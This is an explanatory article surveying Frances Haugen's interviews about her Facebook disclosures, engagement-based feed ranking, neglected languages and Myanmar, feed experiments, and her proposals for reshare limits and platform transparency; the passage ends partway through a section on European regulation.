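# Frances Haugen's interviews on platform harms and humane technology

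## Frances Haugen, her disclosures and her main interviews

Frances Haugen is an American data scientist and former Facebook product manager who, in 2021, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal research and gave them to regulators and *The Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper based a series of articles, the Facebook Files, on them. Haugen later testified before the US Senate and several European parliaments, founded a non-profit called Beyond the Screen, and in 2023 published a memoir, *The Power of One*. She has explained her views at greatest length in interviews, most of them for podcasts and radio. She gave them mainly around the time of the disclosures, the book tour, and the October 2026 release of *The Social Reckoning*, a feature film about her.

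### From search engines to Facebook

Haugen studied electrical and computer engineering at Olin College and later earned an MBA at Harvard, according to Fortune (2021). Her first job was at Google, working on search quality, which meant choosing which web pages to show for a query, and how and when to show them. In WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer*, a July 2023 radio interview, she described the project she was proudest of. A search engine answers queries from an index, which she compared to a library with limited shelf space. In her comparison, Google had been shelving whole books, and she found a way to pick out the pages worth keeping. This made room for more varied content and more languages. She later worked at Yelp and Pinterest.

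Few product managers at the time had worked on products that run on algorithms, and Facebook's recruiters wrote to Haugen about four times a year. In 2018 she replied that she would join only to work on misinformation, and Facebook had such a job. She had watched a close friend come to believe conspiracy theories he had found online during the 2016 election, and she told WBUR that without that experience she would have ignored the recruiter.

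She started in June 2019 as product manager for civic misinformation, meaning false claims that bear on politics and public order. Facebook already paid journalists to check popular stories, but most countries had no such fact-checkers, and even in India they might check only a couple of hundred stories a month. Haugen's team had to find remedies for the misinformation that fact-checkers didn't reach. She told WBUR that within a couple of months she saw the task was impossible as Facebook had set it. The company counted nothing as false until a fact-checker had ruled on it, so her team could not measure its own results. According to the introduction to a talk she gave at Cambridge, MCTD's *Frances Haugen* (2022), she later moved to counter-espionage. She left the company in 2021.

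### What she disclosed

Cadwalladr (2026) writes in *'We have a $1tn company acting desperate'* that Haugen photographed the documents one by one and gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the *Journal*. WBUR's presenter said there were 22,000 pages, while Pascual (2026) wrote of 21,000 documents in *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents*. Both probably mean the same batch, and about 22,000 pages is the safer description.

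The disclosures also formed the basis of eight complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of listed companies, according to TIME in 2021. American and European news organisations received redacted copies. On 5 October 2021 Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy", as she recounts in her memoir. She later gave evidence to the British and European parliaments and to both chambers of the French parliament.

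The *Journal*'s first four stories covered much of what people still cite. Newcomer's *Talking Threads With the Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2023) summarises them:

- A programme named cross check gave prominent users special treatment when Facebook enforced its rules.
- In the company's own research, 32% of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies.
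- A change meant to favour "meaningful social interactions" in the feed gave more reach to posts that stirred up conflict and anger.
- Outside the United States, Facebook had failed to apply many moderation practices that it treated as basic at home.

Other documents dealt with human traffickers who used the company's services openly. Eric Newcomer, the journalist who hosts the podcast, questioned how damning all this was. He did not find it strange that a company would take extra care over decisions about public figures. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, objected to this whole portrayal of the company in a post that WBUR quoted, arguing that a company that wanted to ignore research would hardly have set up a leading research programme. His argument is a better response to a charge of indifference than to the *Journal*'s reporting, which concerned what Facebook did once it had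 the research.

### Feeds, ranking and moderation

A feed is the stream of posts, pictures and videos that a user scrolls through in an app such as Facebook or Instagram, and it is different for every user. Haugen told Newcomer that by 2019, 60% of what Americans viewed in Facebook's feed came from groups, though people tend to think of the feed as news from friends and family. Groups are shared forums that can have a million members or more.

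Haugen says 100,000 or more posts could appear in a person's feed each time they open the app. Software called a ranking algorithm gives each post a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In Next Question's *Frances Haugen* (2023), an interview with the journalist Katie Couric, she said the score depends partly on whether the post resembles things the person has seen before and whether its author tends to produce material that people engage with.

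Engineers can also favour a whole class of posts. By Haugen's account, Facebook multiplied the scores of live videos by 850 so that they would appear at the top of feeds. Before the 2020 US election, it cut the multiplier to 65 for all live videos, whatever they showed, because live video is hard to monitor.

The company also chooses what the score should predict. Haugen told WBUR that Facebook used to favour posts that kept people on the site for longer, but switched in 2018 to posts that people were likely to click on, comment on or reshare. Her central complaint about Facebook is that this engagement-based ranking gives the widest distribution to the most extreme content.

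Content moderation, by contrast, means finding individual posts that break the rules and removing, labelling or demoting them. It often happens too late. Haugen told Couric that a fact-check took two or three days on average and that Facebook's partners completed perhaps a few thousand a month for some three billion users. Software works faster but misses a great deal. When Haugen gave evidence in London, the chair of the British parliament's Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill compared Facebook's report that it removed 97% of the hate speech it found with her documents, which suggested that its AI found only 2% to 3% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true, because the 97% excludes hate speech that Facebook never detected.

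### The Center for Humane Technology

Several of Haugen's longer interviews took place on *Your Undivided Attention*, the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center, hosts it with Aza Raskin. The Center uses "humane technology" to mean technology designed to serve people's wellbeing and shared institutions instead of capturing their attention.

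That formula is loose, and the Center's work gives a better idea of what it covers. In 2021 the Center launched #OneClickSafer, a campaign to make Facebook change a single feature, the reshare button. The same month, it argued that such tweaks were the easy part, and that lasting reform would need outside regulation and new business models.

### The conversations on *Your Undivided Attention*

Haugen first appeared on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast on 18 October 2021, thirteen days after her Senate testimony. The distinctive point in that episode, *A Conversation with Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021), is that a safety system costs as much to build for a small language as for a large one, so speakers of small languages get weaker protection. The episode also covers her support for a chronological feed.

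The episode of 23 November 2022 is a conversation with Harris at the Washington launch of the Council for Responsible Social Media, a cross-party campaign group. Center for Humane Technology's *Real Social Media Solutions, Now with Frances Haugen* (2022) adds specific remedies. One is to make people open a link before sharing it. Another is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), a US bill that would require large platforms to give independent researchers access to data.

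On 13 February 2024 she joined a panel on the Senate hearing where social media executives were questioned and Zuckerberg apologised to bereaved families. Center for Humane Technology's *U.S. Senators Grilled Social Media CEOs. Will Anything Change?* (2024) names her as a panellist and corrects one of her figures. She had said Snap takes three or four minutes to remove exploitative content, but Snap's report gave a median of six. The error is small, but she also gave many of the other numbers in these interviews from memory.

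### The book tour of 2023

*The Power of One* is part memoir and part argument for transparency. Haugen called it "a policy book for people who don't like policy books". In the introduction, she argues that anyone can take a new iPhone apart to check Apple's claims, whereas each Facebook user sees only a personalized version of the product and cannot tell whether a bad experience is typical.

Couric's interview, dated 8 June, has the fullest account of Facebook's conduct between the 2020 election and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Newcomer's, on 18 July, is more combative. In it, Haugen explains her term "opaque systems", meaning products whose workings and overall effects outsiders cannot inspect, and applies it to large language models as well as social media. The interview on WBUR's *On Point*, on 28 July, has the best account of her career and a long exchange about AI.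 The presenter also pressed her on experiments with Facebook's algorithm that the journal *Science* had published the day before.

Haugen talks more about her own plans in Bob Sullivan's *The Frances Haugen interview*, an episode of the podcast *Debugger*. She describes a simulated social network for teaching, and a proposal that platforms publish how many children are online after midnight. Sullivan's page is undated, but the interview is probably from about the middle of 2023, because Haugen mentions the Surgeon General's advisory on social media and speaks of her book as forthcoming. The podcaster Rich Roll focused his interview on the tools available to platforms, and was struck by her belief that social media could bring out the best in people.

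### The film and the interviews of 2026

Haugen's new round of interviews began in June, before the film and two months after a New Mexico jury found against Meta (Facebook's name since late 2021) over the safety of minors. She told Pascual, of the Spanish newspaper *El País*, that things were worse than when she leaked the documents. She expected the next big legal battle to be over the AI "friends" that children talk to.

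*The Social Reckoning* opened on 9 October. Aaron Sorkin wrote and directed it as a successor to *The Social Network*, his earlier film about Facebook's origins (NPR, *Aaron Sorkin warns of Facebook's recklessness in 'The Social Reckoning'*, 2026). Mikey Madison plays Haugen, who consulted on the production but told Cadwalladr, of the news site The Nerve, that the film is "inspired by", not "based on", her story. The film takes the most liberties with chronology, interweaving her disclosures with the Capitol attack, although she came forward about nine months after it.

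Haugen described another gap in the film to Hinchliffe (2026) in *'The Social Reckoning' is Frances Haugen's story, not Mark Zuckerberg's*, a *Fortune* article. The film leaves out Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer at the time, and so loses the natural way to show what happened in Myanmar and Sri Lanka. Events there were central to Haugen's reasons for acting, so the film is a poor guide to her argument. Hinchliffe also reports that Haugen has recently been supporting whistleblowers at AI companies.

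The other interviews of that autumn vary in focus:

- KQED's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen on Facebook's 'Social Reckoning'* deals with the personal and professional cost of going public.
- Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026) has the sharpest challenge on free speech, from the libertarian magazine's Robby Soave. Haugen also argues there against sweeping bans on social media for minors.
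- Connor, in *Facebook whistleblower*, a profile for *Prospect*, quotes her view that Zuckerberg is not evil but works under historically unusual conditions.
- Dockterman (2026), in *Mikey Madison and Frances Haugen Discuss 'The Social Reckoning' and Mark Zuckerberg*, brought her together with the actor who plays her, for *TIME*.
- WKNO's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), a segment of the radio programme *Here & Now*, applies her experience to the control of AI.

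### Transcripts and show notes

*On Point* and *Debugger* are the best sources for Haugen's exact words because both published full transcripts. Software produced the transcripts of the Couric and Newcomer interviews and made mistakes in them, such as writing "Hogan" for Haugen and "me and Mark" for Myanmar in Couric's. Where a broadcaster offers only show notes, the host or producer wrote them, so any claim in them is at best a paraphrase of Haugen.

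| Date | Interview | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2021 | *Your Undivided Attention* (Center for Humane Technology) | Show notes |
| 23 November 2022 | *Your Undivided Attention* (Center for Humane Technology) | Show notes |
| 8 June 2023 | Katie Couric (Next Question) | Machine transcript |
| Mid-2023 | *Debugger* (Sullivan) | Full transcript |
| 18 July 2023 | Newcomer | Machine transcript and edited excerpts |
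| 28 July 2023 | *On Point* (WBUR) | Full transcript |
| 2023 | Rich Roll | Show notes |
| 13 February 2024 | *Your Undivided Attention* (Center for Humane Technology) | Show notes; transcript on the podcast site Metacast |
| 7 June 2026 | *El País* (Pascual) | Print interview |
| 28 or 29 September 2026 | KQED | Show notes |
| 5 October 2026 | Reason | Host's summary |
| 6 October 2026 | *Prospect* (Connor) | Profile with quotations |
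| 6 October 2026 | The Nerve (Cadwalladr) | Questions and answers in print |
| 6 or 7 October 2026 | *TIME* (Dockterman) | Joint print interview |
| 7 October 2026 | *Here & Now* (WKNO) | Short summary |
| 9 October 2026 | *Fortune* (Hinchliffe) | Article with quotations |

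## How she says ranking algorithms cause harm

Haugen says that Facebook earns advertising money from the time people spend on it, and that the engagement-based ranking it adopted in 2018 favours provocative posts. She says people who post for a living notice this and learn to post more provocatively. In her evidence in London, transcribed in UK Parliament's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), she called the favouring of divisive content a side effect of choices Facebook made for other reasons.

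### From advertising to angry posts

Facebook earns money when people scroll past adverts, and Haugen told Newcomer that this gave it a strong motive to keep every feed full of stimulating posts. In London she said that 1% shorter sessions meant 1% less revenue. This motive explains a feed that maximises time, which by her account Facebook had until 2018, but not why the company then changed what the feed maximised.

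Haugen traces the harm to a decline in posting. Facebook's feed depends on users' posts, and by 2018 people were writing fewer of them. In experiments, Facebook showed some users' posts to more and more people until the posts had collected extra likes, and found that those users then posted more. Publicly, the company said it wanted to replace mindless scrolling with "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), but Haugen says any interaction counted, including bullying in the comments. In the Rhodes Center podcast interview *Can Social Media and Democracy Co-exist?* (2022), she added that when Facebook polled users six months later, they found their feeds less meaningful than before.

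The 2018 change was less of a break than Haugen makes it sound. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported for *The Washington Post* that Facebook had treated an emoji reaction as worth five likes since 2017. A company spokeswoman told CNN that ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that MSI was no "sea change". In 2018, Facebook gave engagement new weights and made it the goal. Staff put the first version together in just over a month, according to an internal note that CNN quoted.

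*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, gives some of those weights. A like earned 1 point. As of January 2018, a reshare earned 5 and a text comment 15 to 30, depending partly on its length. The example below uses the reported weights, with 15 for every comment, but the numbers of responses are invented. It leaves out the many other signals in the real system, which makes a separate prediction for each user.

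| Predicted responses per 1,000 viewers | Points each | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 80 (80 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 4 (20 points) | 40 (200 points) |
| Reshares | 5 | 4 (20 points) | 20 (100 points) |
| Comments | 15 | 4 (60 points) | 40 (600 points) |
| Total | | 92 responses, 180 points | 120 responses, 920 points |

The angry post draws only 30% more responses than the calm one but scores five times as many points. If people spent 40 seconds reading the calm post and 25 on the angry one, ranking by reading time would have put the calm post first.

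Most of the gap comes from comments, although public criticism of the formula focused on the angry emoji. The Cato Institute objected that all the emoji reactions, not only "angry", counted five times as much as a like, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This answers the criticism of the emoji well, but it doesn't answer Haugen's argument, because the angry post in the example still outscores the other by 720 points to 160 without any emoji reactions. By September 2020 Facebook had cut the weight of reactions to between 0 and 2 points.

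Haugen's argument assumes that provocative posts draw more comments and reshares, and for this she relies on Facebook's own research. She cites an internal report that the more hostile the comments under a publisher's posts, the more likely people were to click through to that publisher. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes another internal finding, that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Haugen also told Newcomer that each new comment could return a post to the top of the feed, which would keep bringing arguments back. Meta's description of its ranking includes posts "with new activity" among the candidates.

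Zuckerberg had conceded much of this in a November 2018 essay. He wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they disliked it. His remedy was to train software to find such posts and show them to fewer people. Haugen often summarises the essay as an admission that engagement-based ranking is dangerous without AI, which is stronger than what he wrote. She objects that the software missed nearly all hate speech and, by the figure she gave in London, caught only 0.8% of content inciting violence.

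### How publishers and parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral and that this encouraged publishers to make more of them. According to Hagey and Horwitz's *Journal* article (2021), he pointed to a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying". It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly.

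In Haugen's favourite example, Facebook sent researchers to Europe before the European elections, and parties on the left and right told them they could tell the algorithm had changed. The parties said people used to read posts such as a white paper on agricultural policy, even if few commented. Now such posts reached few people, and the parties were taking positions that their own voters disliked. Haugen told the Rhodes Center that "Facebook voted first", by the time people reach the ballot box.

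She puts those elections in 2018, though they took place in May 2019. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* supports the substance of her claim, citing a 2019 internal report in which parties in the EU, Taiwan and India said that the change had "forced them to skew negative". Publishers and politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own bad behaviour, but the complaint is more credible because rivals in several countries shared it and made it to the company rather than to voters.

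Haugen says the same bias affects political advertising. Facebook charges less for adverts it expects people to engage with, so a divisive advert costs less to run than a compassionate one. In 2022 she said the difference was five to ten times, without giving a source.

Zuckerberg rejected her account in an October 2021 post. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* describes it as a 1,300-word statement suggesting she had cherry-picked the documents. He called it illogical that Facebook would push angry content for profit, since advertisers don't want to appear beside it. He also asked why a company that didn't care would employ more people to fight harmful content than any other company in its field.

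In London, Haugen answered the point about advertisers. She said Facebook has no interest in hate as such, but it needs people to keep producing posts and accepts the hate that results. This meets his objection, because he was disputing a charge of deliberate promotion that she doesn't make. Her reply about staffing, on WBUR in 2023, is weaker. She said, fairly, that a larger safety staff proves little because Facebook had several times as many users as Twitter ever had. But she also said that Facebook had since dismissed many of its researchers, which isn't evidence about its efforts in 2021. Outsiders can't settle whether the research was cherry-picked without seeing the rest of it.

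### Groups, invitations and heavy users

Haugen says ranking does more harm when it has more posts to choose from. A group of half a million people might produce 500 to 1,000 posts a day, of which perhaps three reach a given member's feed. If the algorithm favours provocative posts even slightly, those three will be among the most provocative posted that day. She compared the posts to variants of a virus, because the group generates many and the ones that spread best get out.

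Her argument relies heavily on her estimate that 60% of what Americans saw came from groups. In London she warned that the number was "based on recollection" and that she had no document for it. Two years later, she repeated the estimate to Newcomer without that warning.

Facebook also showed group posts to people who had never joined. Haugen believed that an organiser could invite about 2,200 people a day. The group's posts then appeared in the invitees' feeds for a month, and Facebook treated anyone who engaged with one as a follower. The Center for Humane Technology calls this a "ghost acceptance" in its notes. Haugen also told the Rhodes Center that in 2016, 65% of people who joined neo-Nazi groups in Germany did so because Facebook had suggested the groups to them.

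The same notes list another problem, that the most active 1% of users skew the algorithm for everyone else. Some outside support comes from a study covered in The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*. The researchers Hindman, Lubin and Davis examined 219 very active users and judged that 68% spread misinformation, posted spam, made bigoted comments or wished violence on their enemies. Facebook replied that it ranks posts by what it predicts each person wants to see, "not what the most active users do". That describes the final ordering, but the software has to learn its predictions from past engagement, and heavy users supply far more of it than anyone else. The study describes how these users behave but doesn't measure how much they change other people's feeds.

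Haugen also argues that averages hide the harm because exposure is uneven. Facebook's analysts divided Americans into 600 communities by interest, and she says a few of these received 80% of the misinformation about COVID-19, while most people's feeds were fine. She has described those few both as 4% of the communities and as 4% of the population. These descriptions aren't equivalent, since she says a community could have 500 members or three million.

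### Small languages and Myanmar

If Facebook relies on software to make its ranking safe, countries where the software doesn't work get the ranking without the protection. Haugen said at Cambridge that Facebook had about 160 safety systems for American English but might have four or five in another language that it claimed to support. Accuracy also varied, and in one language, which she thought was an Arabic dialect, the software labelled 76% of counterterrorism content as terrorism.

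Her explanation is that small languages cost as much to protect as large ones, but their users often bring in far less revenue. In the Cambridge talk, which MCTD published, she said that Facebook made about $55 per person in the United States and Canada, $14.50 in Europe, $4.50 in Asia and $2.50 elsewhere. She gave no period, but the amounts are close to Meta's quarterly figures at the time. By these figures, an American user brings in 22 times as much as one in Africa. An internal Facebook note supports the general picture. Its author wrote that the software for recognising civic content "does not have high coverage in many At-Risk countries".

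Myanmar is her main example. Facebook had entered the country with Free Basics, which exempted Facebook, but not the rest of the web, from mobile data charges. Haugen told the British committee that the company had no software there to detect hate speech or misinformation, because too few people spoke the language. She told WBUR that only one person at Facebook spoke Burmese, and that this person had no way to get their warnings to senior managers.

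WBUR's presenter, quoting *The Power of One*, said that Facebook had helped facilitate 25,000 deaths and the displacement of 700,000 people. Estimates of the deaths vary, and a UN fact-finding mission called 10,000 a conservative figure. Haugen said on air that the UN had "very clearly" found Facebook at fault through negligence, which overstates the mission's findings. The mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate and had responded slowly and ineffectively, but the mission also called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

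The mass killings of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, began in August 2017, before Facebook switched to MSI in 2018, so Myanmar can't be evidence about that change. It is still good evidence for Haugen's claim about neglected languages. Her own observations date from 2019, when her team went to upgrade an inbox that Facebook had promised human rights groups for urgent warnings. They found it so out of date that it needed six months' work.

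Haugen considers the harm caused by ranking algorithms the central issue. In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), she said her disclosures were "not about teenage mental health" but about people dying in countries where Facebook is the internet. She thought 10 to 20 million lives were at stake over twenty years, but offered no calculation for that number.

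### Teenagers and the comparison with *Vogue*

American coverage still focused on teenagers. Newcomer put the sceptical case to Haugen, asking whether Instagram was really so different from *Vogue*, since girls were unhappy about their bodies long before the app existed.

Haugen agreed that the unhappiness predated Instagram. But *Vogue* has a limited number of pages each month, she said, and a girl who rereads them gets bored. Instagram never runs out of posts, and it "progressively pushes you towards more and more extreme content". A 13-year-old might search for healthy recipes and, just by clicking on what it shows her, end up with material about extreme dieting.

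The first half of this reply is plainly true, and there is some evidence for the second. Haugen told the British committee that Facebook had run this experiment, and that following Instagram's recommendations led from healthy recipes to anorexia content within a week. Facebook's researchers also created an account for an imaginary conservative mother in North Carolina, Carol Smith. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook recommended groups devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory to her within two days, and that although she joined none of them, her feed was full of rule-breaking groups and pages within a week. Test accounts like these show that the software can push people towards extremes, but not how many real teenagers it pushes or how far.

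The 32% figure from Facebook's research on teenage girls doesn't answer Newcomer's question, which would have required asking the same girls about magazines. The figure covers only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, so it doesn't mean that Instagram harms a third of all girls. It also reflects what the girls themselves believed, with no comparison group to show how they would have felt without the app. It does show that many of these girls blamed Instagram for making them feel worse, and that Facebook knew they did.

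Haugen told the committee that Facebook's own research had found Instagram worse for teenagers than other social media. She explained that TikTok is about doing fun things with friends, while Instagram is about bodies and lifestyles. She also cited large internal surveys in which 5.8% to 8% of 14-year-olds said they couldn't control their use and that it was harming their health, schooling or work. Because few children that age are so self-aware, she guessed that the real share was 15% or 20%, a figure that may be right but that the surveys don't support.

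### What experiments on feeds have found

The most direct test of Haugen's argument is to change people's feeds and measure the effects. Meta let outside academics do this around the 2020 US election, and *Science* published the first results on 27 July 2023. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen volunteers got a chronological feed for three months while the others kept the usual ranking. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

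The volunteers with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms, which fits Haugen's premise that Facebook ranks posts to keep people on the site. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, didn't measurably change.

Haugen objected on WBUR the next day that Facebook had turned off the algorithm but left people in groups with a million members. She said nobody belonged to such groups when feeds were chronological, because one group would have flooded the feed. She had raised this problem before seeing the results, telling the Rhodes Center fourteen months earlier that a chronological feed would not work in Facebook's existing design and that the groups would have to change too. Her objection is a good reason to doubt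 that the study tested the product she wants. But she was wrong to suggest that people's behaviour hadn't changed, because they spent much less time on the platforms.

Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) later criticized the study's comparison group in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Facebook had made dozens of emergency changes to its ranking around the election, and estimated that these cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter. If so, the study compared a chronological feed with an unusually careful version of the algorithm.

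More recent research gives more support to Haugen's claim about provocation, though on a different platform, X (formerly Twitter). *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that X's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. This effect is real but moderate, and users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

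In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues then tested whether such posts change people's feelings. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for ten days. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed people more or fewer of them. Over the ten days, this shifted feelings towards the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, a small change that the researchers compared to about three years of change in the United States.

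*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, reports the result most relevant to Haugen's objection. The researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on several issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Haugen had said much the same about groups, arguing that an algorithm shapes what people are connected to and that those connections remain after someone switches it off. However, neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off affected how hostile people felt towards the other party.

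These experiments give publishers and politicians no reason to change what they post, since both write for everyone on a platform and only a few thousand volunteers see a different feed.

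## Who she holds responsible and what she wants changed

Haugen blames Facebook's leaders for their decisions, but she expects any company to make similar choices if nobody outside can check its work. Most of her proposals therefore concern what companies must build or disclose, and few depend on better people taking charge.

### Employees and the public

Haugen says people who work on safety at Facebook can either quit or stay and burn out. In its notes on her 2022 conversation with Harris, the Center for Humane Technology attributes this to Facebook expecting kind, conscientious employees to protect public safety inside a business that has to keep growing.

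Haugen took a third course and went to the public. She told Newcomer that she decided to do so in December 2020, less than thirty days after the US election. In a Zoom meeting, managers told the Civic Integrity team, which worked on elections and political violence, how important its members were. They then said the company was dissolving the team and moving its work into other departments. She concluded that "Facebook had given up". The same day she opened LinkedIn and found a message from Horwitz, the *Journal* reporter.

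Facebook later said it had merged the team into a larger one so that the original team's methods could help in other areas, such as health. The reorganisation alone doesn't establish whether Haugen or Facebook was right about the company's motives.

Haugen's disclosures also made work harder for the researchers who stayed. Anneke Buffone studied addiction and the protection of minors at Meta, and is now testifying against the company. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wir durften die entscheidenden Fragen nicht stellen* (2026), she says that after the Facebook Files it became harder and harder to ask critical questions or make clear safety recommendations. A company that fears leaks has a reason to do less safety research, which strengthens the case for requiring it by law.

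Haugen has less faith in lone individuals than the title of her memoir, *The Power of One*, suggests. In a 2022 interview, All Tech Is Human's *Frances Haugen’s Vision for a Better Tech Future*, she said that any solution dependent on her was "doomed". She would consider it a success if a million people could discuss social media design as competently as she can.

Haugen draws a comparison with Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book on car safety led to new federal laws within a year. She told Sullivan that Nader had perhaps 100,000 automotive engineers who already knew he was right. He also had allies with money at stake. Insurers paid for research into why cars crashed because they wanted manufacturers to bear the cost, and injury lawyers looked for defects. Haugen calls this an "ecosystem of accountability". Her example suggests that a million informed people would achieve little unless some of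 them had a financial or legal reason to act.

### Zuckerberg and the staffing problem

"It's not that Mark [Zuckerberg] is evil," Haugen told Connor in October 2026. She said society had taken 150 years to develop checks on physical products, such as crash tests for cars, and that Meta was the first company to sell an intangible, personalised product at its scale. Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so other investors can't remove him. She told Hinchliffe that few people with so much power face so few checks.

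She sounded harsher five years earlier. *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), her written evidence to the Senate, says Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer and chose profit instead. The two positions are compatible, since a leader without checks on his power is still responsible for his choices, but she now emphasizes the lack of checks more than the choices.

At the Senate hearing she was most specific about staffing. She said Facebook took on more projects than it had people for, which led to scandals that made it harder to recruit. The company could escape this cycle, she said, only by "declaring moral bankruptcy". She wanted Facebook to admit that it had made mistakes and needed help, the way a bankrupt business admits that it can't meet its obligations and gets a chance to start again.

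Companies facing lawsuits have good reason to avoid such admissions. Meta did not admit wrongdoing when it settled with the states in August 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Haugen has also offered an explanation of the shortage that is kinder to Facebook. She told Sullivan that SpaceX can hire engineers who studied aeronautics for ten years at public expense, but no university teaches social network design, so platforms have to train their own safety staff.

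### Slowing down sharing

Haugen prefers safety by design to content moderation, and her favourite examples add a small delay to sharing. One would require people to open a link before sharing it, so that they can't pass on an article after reading only the headline. Twitter tried a milder version in 2020, a prompt that people could dismiss. Twitter reported that those who saw it opened articles 40% more often. This is good evidence that a prompt gets people to open articles, but it doesn't show that they then shared fewer false ones.

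The other example is a limit on the reshare button. Once a post has passed through several people, the button stops working, and anyone who wants to spread it further has to copy and paste it. Haugen suggested a limit of five steps on WhatsApp and two on Facebook. Nobody has to judge the post, so the limit works even on encrypted messages that the company can't read.

A small delay can have a large effect because sharing compounds. In a hypothetical case where 100 people share a post and each share leads to 1.5 more, people will have shared it about 11,300 times after ten rounds. If having to copy and paste cuts that rate to 0.75 from the third round on, the total is about 650. The effect builds over successive rounds, so the limit hardly affects a post that only a few friends pass on. However, it would slow a flood warning as much as a rumour.

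Haugen says such changes would reduce misinformation as much as Facebook's whole fact-checking programme does. In the Center's 2022 notes, this claim is attributed to her about both measures, but when she spoke to Newcomer in 2023, she made it only about the two-step limit on Facebook.

She cited no study on either occasion, and the available evidence is indirect. Leaked Facebook research found that links and photos that reached someone as a reshare of a reshare were four times as likely as usual to be misinformation. After WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limits in 2020, it reported a 70% fall in messages forwarded many times, though this figure covers both true and false messages. The claim is still plausible, mainly because fact-checkers checked so few posts.

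The Center's #OneClickSafer campaign asked Facebook to remove the reshare button after two levels of sharing. In November 2022, more than a year after launching the campaign, the Center was still asking people to join.

Haugen's more ambitious proposal is to change what the ranking algorithm promotes. She told Newcomer that Facebook should boost people whose posts draw constructive replies from both Republicans and Democrats. She cited an internal paper on the idea and said the change would reduce hate speech and misinformation "for free". Newcomer pointed out that Facebook would still be steering what people see. He was right, because someone has to decide which divisions matter and which replies are constructive, whereas limits on resharing don't require those decisions.

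### The social balance sheet

Outsiders can't tell whether such changes work unless companies publish the results. Haugen told Newcomer that Facebook has to report its profits and expenses but not a "social balance sheet", meaning the harm its products do to everyone else. This harm is harder to see than a factory's pollution of a river because each user sees only their own feed.

This is why she contrasts Facebook with Apple, whose phones anyone can take apart. Google's search engine is somewhere in between. Haugen said she could teach Newcomer enough programming in three weeks to test what Google shows and leaves out. To test Facebook, they would have to persuade about 20 volunteers to install software that recorded what appeared on their phones. Governments had asked her how many moderators spoke their language, because Facebook didn't have to tell them.

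The contrast is too generous to Apple. Taking an iPhone apart shows which chip is inside, but not how Apple ranks apps in its store. Her term "opaque system" is a better way to make the distinction, because it covers any product whose important parts run on a company's own computers.

Haugen told Sullivan that a few regularly reported figures would change companies' behaviour, and she doesn't insist that researchers get all the raw data. One such figure is how many people regret using an app, which could appear on a label like a refrigerator's energy rating. Newcomer worried that detailed rules would burden start-ups and end up helping Facebook. Haugen's answer was a free public guide to known harms and remedies, so that new companies wouldn't need Facebook's two decades of research. That would make compliance cheaper, though a start-up would still have to collect the data.

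### European disclosure and American "fences"

The law Haugen admires most is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022. As she described it to Newcomer, a company has to disclose the risks it knows about, explain how it will reduce them, provide data that shows progress, and answer regulators' questions. Each platform can choose its own remedies. She told Sullivan that the threat of fines also helps safety staff, whom managers otherwise see as a cost.

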